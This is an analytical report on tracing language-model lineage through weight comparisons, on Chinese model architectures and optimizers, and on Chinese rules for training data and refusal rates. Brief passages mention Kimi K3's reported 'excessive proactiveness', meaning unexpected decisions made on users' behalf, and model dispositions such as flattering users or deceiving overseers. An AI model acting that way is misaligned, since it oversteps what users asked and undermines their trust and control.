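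The Stanford students admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's and apologised, the South China Morning Post reported. They said the third student, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code and hadn't answered their request for the training code, according to Yicai Global. They then withdrew the model, according to Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model*. They admitted only to the similar design, but an architecture contains no knowledge of bamboo slips, so copied weights are the most likely explanation for the model's knowledge of them. The Chinese model they apparently copied had itself started from Meta's Llama 3, an American model.

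### Testing descent from the weights

Accusers rarely have unpublished data that could expose copying, but anyone can compare published weights. Comparison is difficult because each layer of a network contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary. If you shuffle the units and rearrange their connections to match, the weights look completely different but the model gives exactly the same answers. Ordinary training doesn't shuffle units, however, so the 500th unit of a model built from another's weights should still resemble the 500th unit of the original.

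Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. It calculates a p-value, the probability of finding at least as much similarity if the models had started from separate random weights:

1. Measure the similarity between the two models' weights.
2. Shuffle the units of one model and measure again. Repeat this 99 times, for example.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to the other model as the original was. With k such copies, the p-value is (k + 1)/100.

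If the models are related, the original order should match the other model more closely than every shuffled copy does, which gives a p-value of 0.01. If they are unrelated, it should match no better than any other order. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the paired units have the same positions. Zhu and colleagues tried both versions on 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210. One descendant of Llama 2 had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The faster version also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

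A dishonest developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units after training, so Zhu and colleagues designed another that uses the models' internal activity. In most modern models, many units combine two signals, and any shuffle has to move both together. The test pairs the two models' units once by the first signal and once by the second. If the models are related, the two pairings should agree, even if the units have been shuffled. This test doesn't give an exact p-value, but it separated related from unrelated models even after the researchers retrained one of the layers it examines from scratch.

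Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start instead with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. They take the tokens that both models know and find the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. For related models, that rotation should be close to a simple reordering of the numbers. Their estimate of the p-value is

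ln p ≈ ln(n!) − c²/2

where n is the length of each embedding and c measures how close the rotation is to a reordering, with a maximum of n.

They tested this on a small Qwen model by giving it a new tokenizer, discarding its embeddings and training it on 12 billion tokens. Here n is 896, so ln(n!) is about 5,200. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and c²/2 was about 4,500, which is below ln(n!) and so no evidence of descent. By the end, c was 325.9 and c²/2 was about 53,100, which gives a p-value of roughly 10 to the power of −20,800. The layers the model had kept had evidently pulled the new embeddings back into the old arrangement.

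Both teams also trained models on the same data starting from different random weights, and neither team's tests identified them as related. Comparing models' internal representations or outputs is less reliable. REEF, an earlier method that compares representations, gave some pairs of layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B similarity scores above 0.9, although the two models have no known common ancestor. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' predictions did.

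The simplest method, from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), calculates the standard deviation of all the weights in each layer rather than examining individual units. It then compares models by how this measure of spread changes from the first layer to the last. The detection rates in the table come from Zhang and Goldstein's comparison of methods on a public benchmark, with each method's threshold set to allow 1% false alarms.

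| Test | What it compares | Related pairs found at 1% false alarms | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Positions or activity of matching units | Not in the comparison | The simpler versions fail if someone shuffles the units |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Token embeddings, then other weights | 100% | Can miss descent while replacement embeddings are undertrained |
| Yoon and colleagues | Spread of weights in each layer | 99% | Can give unrelated models high scores |
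| REEF | Internal representations | 63% | Can give unrelated models high scores |

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, Yoon and colleagues, of the group HonestAGI, posted a paper claiming, based on their method, that Huawei had upcycled it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means using a smaller model's weights to start a larger one, usually a mixture of experts, and then continuing training.

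Yoon and colleagues compared four kinds of weight matrix in the models' attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found similar patterns outside the attention layers and showed that their method could identify a Qwen model that Alibaba had made by upcycling. Huawei's published code also contained a leftover copyright notice naming the Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost.

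Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). This could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse another company's code without using its weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, The Decoder reported.

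*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that the method gave high scores to models with a common base, but that independent models' scores overlapped with those of models from the same series, even around 0.92. The paper's scores are rescaled, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Pangu's 0.927.

For weights centred on zero, the measure they propose instead is proportional to the standard deviation within a layer, so it is almost the same quantity, though they apply it to more kinds of matrix. Models of different sizes from one series score higher on it than independent models do, which suggests that a similar training recipe can raise the score even without copying. Shared training data can also raise it, since *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) found that different models acquired similar standard deviations after fine-tuning on the same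 dataset. Each comparison uses only one number per layer, so two smooth curves can match well by coincidence.

These objections don't refute the accusation. The method has a high detection rate, 99%, and Pangu's match with Qwen is much closer than most of the others in the paper. But Yoon and colleagues went well beyond their evidence when they wrote that Pangu's core contributors were probably aware of misconduct, because comparing weights can't show what people knew. They also gave inconsistent figures for the length of Pangu's training, 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu as a model of "unclear origin" in their own comparison of 25 models. Descent from Qwen is plausible but unproven, and anyone can apply the stronger tests because Huawei published the weights. Both companies are Chinese, so the answer affects how many separate Chinese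 lineages there are but not how independent they are of American ones.

### Western products built on Chinese weights

In March 2026, the American company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without saying that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed the connection when they asked, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that the company should have mentioned Kimi at launch. Unlike in the Pangu dispute, there was no doubt about where the weights came from.

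Cursor had a good commercial reason to do this. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor and 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi weights (handyai, *Model Drop*, 2026).

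Cursor stressed how much training it had added, saying that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's own share was reportedly 85%. If those figures are right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base model, and almost six times as much on Composer 2.5.

The computing power used in training is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because in reinforcement learning a lot of it goes into generating attempts at tasks rather than adjusting the weights. Chen and colleagues cite research which found that reinforcement learning mostly leaves the main directions in a weight matrix unchanged. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that pretraining largely determines the statistical shape of a model's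 weights and that post-training barely alters it. But a descendant's predictions can still move far from its parent's, as Code Llama's did. A common base is therefore a good reason to expect Composer and Kimi to share errors, especially gaps in knowledge from pretraining, but nobody can infer how many from the weights alone.

Open research projects build on Chinese weights too. OpenR1-Qwen-7B, from Hugging Face, and OpenThinker3-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B. Chinese developers have also built on Western weights, as with the Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1.

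Borrowing reduces independence equally in either direction. If Composer inherited a blind spot from Kimi, each is a poor check on the other. A customer who has Composer write code and Kimi K2.5 review it is using products from two countries but only one base model. Pairing Composer with Claude might give more diversity, even though both are American products, but Moonshot's alleged training on Claude's answers makes that uncertain.

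### How many separate lineages?

On present evidence, the five leading Chinese series (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax) are separate weight lineages, and none of the disputes traces a current flagship to Western weights. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek and Kimi. Zhang and Goldstein found no statistically significant link between the weights of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, although K2 follows V3's design closely. They also found no link between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence that GLM is a separate lineage is mainly Zhipu's account of its own pretraining, and for MiniMax it is little more than the absence of a credible claim to the contrary. Huawei's account of Pangu would make it a sixth lineage, but HonestAGI claims that it derives from Qwen.

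A model can pass these tests as independent even if its developer trained it on another model's answers, so five weight lineages could still have many of the same blind spots. The results also apply only to the versions tested. Because a company can change its base model between generations, the findings on DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 don't establish the origins of DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3. Outsiders can check the newer models because both developers have published the weights.

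## Architectures and optimizers

Kimi K2 follows DeepSeek-V3's design closely, though their weights show no sign of a common origin. A shared design doesn't pass on what another model has learned, but it could make some mistakes easier to learn than others. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, could have the same effect.

Chinese developers have changed their architectures and optimizers a lot since 2024, mostly to save computing power and memory. Their models are still Transformers, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

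### Compressed and sparse attention

For every token it processes, an attention layer stores a key, which helps later tokens find that token, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Long documents therefore use a lot of memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead stores one short vector per token. Each attention head (one of many searches a layer runs in parallel) reconstructs its own keys and values from that vector. Zhipu also adopted the method, and *GLM-5* reports that it works as well as a common alternative, in which groups of heads share keys and values, and uses less memory.

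Sparse attention also reduces computation. A small extra network scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention uses only those with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model in which some layers merge every few tokens into one entry and use only the highest-scoring entries, while others merge many more tokens at a time and use all the entries. In the smaller V4-Flash, 21 layers use the top 512 entries and 20 use a version of the text compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). At that rate, a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. Both kinds of layer also use the most recent tokens uncompressed.

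*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's long-range attention needs 890 bytes of memory per token, 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. For a million tokens, that is 0.9 gigabytes instead of about 390.

### Linear attention

Alibaba and Moonshot go further and replace ordinary attention in most layers. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token, so the memory doesn't grow with the text. The simplest version adds every new item to what is already there, and old items blur together. Gated DeltaNet, the version in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), writes only a correction:

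e = v − Sᵀk

S_new = S + βkeᵀ

Here S is the memory after some of its contents have faded, k and v are the new token's key and value, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the memory returns 7 for a key whose value should be 10. Simple linear attention would add 10, so the memory would return 17. Gated DeltaNet with a β of 1 would add only the missing 3, so the memory would return 10.

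Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, differs mainly in how its memory fades. Gated DeltaNet fades the whole memory at one rate per token, while Moonshot's method uses 128 rates. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer explains that this lets some parts of the memory last for an entire document while others fade within a few tokens.

A fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text, so both companies keep some layers that can look up individual tokens, about one for every three linear layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams reached this ratio independently. More lookup layers would waste memory, and fewer would weaken recall.

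### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of most layers consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's version uses many small experts instead of a few large ones, so each can specialise more narrowly. It also has shared experts that process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same common patterns. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts, of which the router picks 16, and two shared ones.

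The table shows how current Chinese models combine these methods. The parameter counts for GLM-5.3-Flash come from Zhipu's page *GLM-5.3-Flash*, and the description of its layers comes from Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Long-range attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Compressed, and sparse in some layers |
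| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing | Compressed and sparse |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 linear layers, 24 latent |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, plus 51 billion in lookup tables | 6 billion | Three linear layers for each sparse one |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 34 linear layers, 11 latent and sparse |

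### How Muon differs from AdamW

After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. AdamW, long the standard optimizer, averages each weight's recent gradients and divides the result by their typical size. This keeps weights with small gradients from changing too slowly, but it treats every weight separately, even though the model uses them together in matrices.

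Muon treats each matrix as a whole. Any matrix M can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain a set of directions and Σ contains the strength of each. Muon takes the accumulated gradient, keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to roughly 1, so the update is proportional to UVᵀ. If the strengths were 10, 1 and 0.1, all three directions now count equally. A pattern that appears only faintly in the gradient can therefore change the weights as much as a dominant one.

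Calculating U and V exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down so that no strength is above 1, then repeatedly applies a formula that changes each strength s to

as + bs³ + cs⁵

DeepSeek-V4 does this ten times. In the first eight rounds, a, b and c are 3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315, which raise a strength of 0.1 to 0.34 in one round and to 0.99 in the next. The last two rounds use 2, −1.5 and 0.5 to bring the strengths very close to 1, with a single round taking 0.9 to 1.002.

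Keller Jordan, a researcher in the US, and six co-authors published the Muon optimizer in a 2024 blog post. The Chinese company Moonshot then used it to train the trillion-parameter K2, because good human text is scarce and Muon helps a model learn more from each token, according to *Kimi K2*. *Dion3* (2026) suggests that Moonshot was also lucky. The training software of the time happened to store weights in a way that suited Muon, and K2's many small experts kept most of its matrices small enough to process with little compute.

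At this scale, Muon can make the attention scores of some heads grow out of control. A head computes these scores by comparing each token's query with earlier tokens' keys. Moonshot's variant, MuonClip, adds a step called QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce a head's queries and keys when its scores exceed a limit. Other companies adopted Muon without QK-Clip. Zhipu lets the weights of different heads update at different scales, DeepSeek normalises the queries and keys before comparing them, and Alibaba says its latest design trained smoothly without clipping. DeepSeek and Alibaba still use AdamW for a few parts of the model, such as the token embeddings.

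### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3

K2 is the clearest case of one leading developer adopting another's design. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the expert counts and sizes for K2, and DeepSeek published those for V3 in December 2024.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
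| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | MuonClip |

Moonshot's K2 has 55% more parameters than DeepSeek's V3 but uses 12% fewer per token. Moonshot halved the number of attention heads to reduce the computation needed for long texts. According to *Read on Kimi-K2*, doubling K2's heads would increase computation by 83% at 128,000 tokens and reduce the training error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Zhipu also changed the number of heads in GLM-5, because DeepSeek had chosen the number in V3 to suit Nvidia's H800 chip. These reasons concern computation and hardware, not how the model should behave.

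Later Kimi models kept this design for some time. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that the published settings for Kimi K2.7-Code still name DeepSeek-V3's model type. This shows only that Kimi K2.7-Code and DeepSeek-V3 can run on the same software. Critics used the same sort of evidence against Yi-34B.

### Borrowing across the Pacific

Chinese companies now copy one another's designs within months. GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's linear attention with two of DeepSeek's attention methods and a DeepSeek scheme for passing information between layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in the 24 layers where K3 used latent attention. The companies' models have separate weights, but their designs are increasingly similar.

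Chinese labs also borrow from American work. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3's mixture of experts is essentially the same as that of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which compresses the data going into the experts. DeepSeek-V4 uses a trick that lets an attention head effectively ignore everything, which DeepSeek credits to OpenAI and an earlier paper. The Qwen team's new model has a lookup table that stores information about short sequences of tokens. For this table, the team cites both Google DeepMind and Chinese researchers whose own version appears in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

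Chinese work has also influenced how Western models are trained. The best-known example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and still used for V4. The model attempts a task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so the success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before any rescaling. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Older methods usually needed a second large model to estimate an attempt's expected score. The French company Mistral used a modified GRPO for its reasoning model Magistral in 2025. Moonshot's success with the Muon optimizer also influenced other developers' choices, and the American company Arcee trained its Trinity models with Muon.

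Architectures are harder to trace. Two models from outside China and the West clearly borrow from Chinese designs. *Motif 3* adapts DeepSeek's latent attention and its training objective of predicting several tokens ahead. A.X K2 combines latent attention with 64 heads, for which *A.X K2 Technical Report* cites Moonshot's results.

Mistral Large 3, a European model, may follow DeepSeek-V3's design. It has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, which is close to V3's figures, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) calls its mixture of experts "granular". But that page doesn't mention DeepSeek, and models of similar size can have quite different layouts.

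Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their flagship models, so the evidence above leaves out the models buyers most often want to compare with Chinese ones. These companies could have adopted DeepSeek's methods or invented better ones, and nobody outside would know. The open models show that design ideas spread easily between China and the US, but not how similar Claude and Kimi are inside.

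### Does design change which mistakes a model makes?

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of architecture, because developers usually change several things at once. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's base model roughly matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. But DeepSeek also improved the data and trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion. Kim and colleagues found that models with similar architectures share more errors, but this is also hard to interpret because such models often have similar data.

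In a cleaner test, the Qwen team trained three models with 25 billion parameters each on the same amounts of text, 400 billion tokens and then another 80 billion with longer passages. One model used ordinary attention in every layer. The other two used it in only a quarter of their layers. In the remaining layers, one used sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 128 tokens, and the other used Gated DeltaNet.

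| Test | Ordinary attention | With sliding window | With Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 37.6% | 40.7% | 42.8% |
| MATH | 49.4% | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| EvalPlus (code) | 51.0% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| MultiPL-E (code in several languages) | 39.7% | 41.9% | 47.5% |
| Average of all nine tests | 49.9% | 51.2% | 53.8% |

Design clearly affects ability for a given amount of training, and it affects some abilities more than others. The model with Gated DeltaNet was the best at mathematics but the worst on EvalPlus. These scores don't measure independence, because they don't show whether the models failed the same problems. The model with ordinary attention failed 50.6% of the MATH problems and the one with Gated DeltaNet failed 46.0%. The share that both failed could be anything from 0% to 46%, and would be about 23% if their failures were independent. To find the actual share,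 researchers would need the models' answers to individual questions. They would also need a second model of each design with different starting weights for comparison, because even models with the same design don't miss exactly the same questions.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes an even more tightly controlled comparison. The models each had 31.6 billion parameters, were trained on 300 billion tokens, and differed only in their linear layers, apart from a small adjustment to keep them equal in size. The three types of layer were Moonshot's, Mamba-2 (an American design) and a successor to Gated DeltaNet. This is the right way to compare a Chinese design with an American one, but the results are again average scores in knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense.

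Design probably matters most for long documents. If a clue to misconduct sits in one line of a million-token log, a model with sparse attention can miss it because the scoring network ranked that line too low. A model that relies on linear attention might gradually lose the detail. Two models with different designs might therefore miss different lines, but so might two with the same design, because each learns its own scoring network.

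### Do optimizers find different solutions?

*An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces* (2016), published long before Muon, compared image-recognition networks trained with several optimizers from the same starting weights and on the same batches of data. The networks were about equally accurate but reached very different solutions. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) likewise found that two older types of optimizer led to separate regions of the space of possible weights. But different weights don't necessarily mean different answers, since shuffling a network's units changes its weights but not its output.

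*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should choose optimizers partly for the kind of solution they produce, as they already do with architectures. The most relevant evidence for language models comes from *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), which found that Muon is better than Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, at learning associations that rarely appear in the training data. This fits how Muon works, because a rare fact contributes only weakly to the gradient and Muon strengthens weak directions.

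Two companies could therefore train on the same web pages and produce models that know different obscure facts. The model trained with Muon would probably know more of them, so a buyer could use it to fill in facts the other model lacks but would gain little from doing the reverse. Muon may also more readily learn false claims that appear on only a few pages, since these are rare associations too. As more developers adopt Muon, the optimizer will become another thing their models have in common.

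### Design and dispositions

These experiments measure accuracy, training error or the position of the weights. None of them tests whether a different attention method or optimizer would change a model's dispositions, such as its inclination to flatter users, cut corners or deceive its overseers.

The closest evidence that architecture shapes a model's dispositions is an accidental finding by the Qwen team. They compared models with and without position encoding, the component that gives attention each token's position in the text. The two types hardly differed during pretraining, but after post-training, those without position encoding were much more likely to generate text without stopping. This is a malfunction rather than a disposition in any interesting sense, but it shows that a design choice can affect behaviour in ways that standard pretraining measurements don't detect. The effect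 may depend on the rest of the model, since Raschka notes that Kimi K3 has no position encoding at all.

Developers mostly explain their models' behaviour in terms of training. DeepSeek says that the post-training of V4.1-Flash used no new algorithms and that all the important changes were in the data and tasks. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks, and suggests giving K3 more explicit instructions. An American model with a completely different architecture could pick up the same habit from the same kind of training.

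## Chinese rules on training data and model outputs

A Chinese company can decide how much to train a model on long tasks, but it has much less freedom over how the model talks about the Communist Party, at least if it wants to offer the model to the Chinese public. The rules for such models affect every stage of development, from the choice of web pages for training to the filters on the finished chatbot. A rule that changes pretraining could make a model err differently from American ones on many subjects, while one that just adds refusals or filters would make the model comply only on the surface.

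### The 2023 Interim Measures

On 10 July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other regulators issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, as the Library of Congress reported in *China* (2023). The full English text is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

When training models, companies must use data and base models "that have lawful sources", respect intellectual property, get consent to use personal information, and try to make their data more accurate, objective and diverse. They must also guard against discrimination when they select data and optimise the model.

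A service's outputs must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. They must not incite subversion or separatism or harm the nation's image. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example, by training it further), and tell the authorities.

If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government. In practice, these requirements cover all typical chatbots, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. But the Measures contain no thresholds, so engineers can't work out from them which pages to delete or how often a model must refuse.

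### The standards and their numbers

The thresholds first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is national standard GB/T 45654. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main numbers.

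| What the company checks | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Each data source | Reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Training data, by hand | At least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items must be acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 98% must be acceptable, in a sample of a tenth of the data |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly |
| General test questions | At least 2,000, updated monthly; 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable |
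| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; it must refuse 95% of a sample |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500; it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight violate socialist values, including subversion and separatism but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine. American companies try to prevent many of the same things, so a Chinese model that meets the standard won't necessarily behave differently from theirs.

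The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory. But under the 2024 document, companies were to assess themselves against it and submit the report when they filed, so a company seeking approval could hardly ignore it. A company could admit to failing a provision if it explained why. The American translators of the 2025 standard doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how quickly Chinese companies release models. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax all helped draft that standard, so they presumably considered the thresholds achievable.

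### How a chatbot gets approved

To meet the standard, a company launching a new chatbot in China checks a sample of text from each source before collecting it and again afterwards. It then filters all the text it has kept, using keywords, classifiers and spot checks. Up to 160 of the 4,000 items checked by hand can still be unacceptable. The software check allows 2%, which would be about 660 billion tokens in a corpus as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, if the unacceptable items were of average length. A model can therefore meet the standard and still have learned a great deal about subjects it isn't allowed to discuss.

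For fine-tuning, the company prepares examples that teach the model to answer safely, and a reviewer who did not label them must approve each one. Throughout training, the company must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality.

The company then tests the model on questions from its own collection. The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before processing, so a filter that hides bad answers doesn't help. The model must decline at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and at most 15 of 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions have to cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused to discuss Chinese politics at all would probably fail. The company therefore has to teach the model acceptable answers as well as refusals, and politically safe replies of the kind DeepSeek allegedly collected from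 Claude would be useful for this.

The company submits its assessment, along with its keyword list, test questions and labelling rules, first to the provincial and then to the national office of the CAC. The process takes three to six months, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. ChinaTalk reports that the authorities also test the model directly in several rounds, so a company can't pass just by writing easy questions. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*.

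After launch, the company checks what users type and employs people to monitor the service. It must suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The 2024 threshold was three times in a row or five times in a day, while the current standard lets the company set and announce its own. When a new subject becomes sensitive, the company can add it to the keyword list within a week, whereas changing the model's weights requires more training. An important update to the model requires a new safety assessment.

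### Later rules

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content so that people don't mistake it for human work. The service can add the label after the model answers, so the rule doesn't require changing the model. But it could affect future models, because labels make it easier for developers to remove AI-generated pages from a web crawl.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to supporting AI research and training data, call for ethical rules and risk monitoring, and raise some fines. The Interim Measures rely on that law for penalties, so violations of the Measures may now bring larger fines, but the amendments don't require developers to change how they train their models.

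The rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect in July 2026 and come closer to regulating a model's disposition. The December 2025 draft prohibited emotional manipulation and required companies to intervene when users became dependent or talked about suicide. A company could meet some of these requirements with pop-up reminders and human staff. But compliance would be harder with a model trained to flatter users and keep them talking, whatever the topic, so the rules might change how a companion model treats people, though they needn't affect a coding model from the same company.

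### Weights released abroad and private use

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it publicly there, so a bank doesn't have to file a model that only its staff use. Neither the Measures nor the 2025 standards contain rules on publishing weights. Both would allow Alibaba to release a version of Qwen abroad without ever training it to avoid political topics.

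It's cheaper to train one model for both China and foreign markets, and every copy then has any restrictions that are in its weights, as Liu, Yu and colleagues note in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). If a model runs on a phone in China, the standard also requires a keyword filter on the phone itself, but someone who downloads the same weights in Berlin doesn't have to install one.

The rules also affect which base models Chinese products use. The CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. In 2024, TC260 required anyone building a public service on another company's base model to choose one that had been through filing, which would have ruled out an unfiled version of Llama. The 2025 standard drops that clause, but a product that uses a filed model without altering it can still go through a simpler registration. Changing the weights will probably require a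 full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina. The simpler registration gives small companies a reason to build on Qwen or DeepSeek, which helps keep Western weights out of Chinese products but makes those products more alike.

### EU and US law

The EU and the US mostly require disclosure and risk management. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The US has no general federal law on training data or outputs, but California requires developers to publish a summary of their data, and a 2025 executive order requires "ideological neutrality" from language models that federal agencies buy. None of these rules requires a company to prove that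 its chatbot refuses 95% of a list of forbidden questions. American and European companies therefore have more freedom than Chinese ones to choose what their models refuse, though commercial pressure may lead them to similar choices.

### Which duties could change pretraining

| Duty | Stage | Does it affect downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject bad sources and filter the rest | Pretraining and post-training | Yes, through what the model never reads |
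| Combine foreign with domestic data | Pretraining and post-training | Yes |
| Reach the required rates of safe answers and refusals | Mostly post-training | Yes |
| Check what users type and suspend offenders | Deployment | No |
| Label generated content | Deployment | Usually not |

The rule on foreign data may do little to make Chinese models distinctive, although it sounds like the rule most likely to. A company that uses data from outside mainland China, including data from Hong Kong and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), requires both to be in the same training batch. But neither standard gives a ratio, so a company could argue that even a small share of domestic text is reasonable. Wang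 and colleagues found that Chinese and Western models had similar strengths in most languages. This doesn't suggest that developers had changed their data much for the regulators, although the models in that study are older than the 2025 standards.

Rejecting whole sources could have odder effects. If 6% of the pages on a large forum are unacceptable, the company has to give up the other 94% too, including any good pages on chemistry or car repair. This is how a rule about political content could leave gaps in a model's knowledge of other subjects. How often it happens depends on what counts as a source, and the two standards don't fit together well:

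- The general standard says a source can be a single website or a whole dataset. If Common Crawl counts as one source, its Chinese text could easily fail the 5% test, given how much pornography and gambling Zhang and colleagues found there. If each website counts separately, the company can drop the worst sites and keep the rest.
- The data standard says each source must supply at least 1% of its type of data, such as text in one language. No type could then have more than 100 sources, which makes no sense if every website is a source.

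Companies presumably use whichever definition suits the rule at hand. American developers would also discard many of the sources these companies reject.

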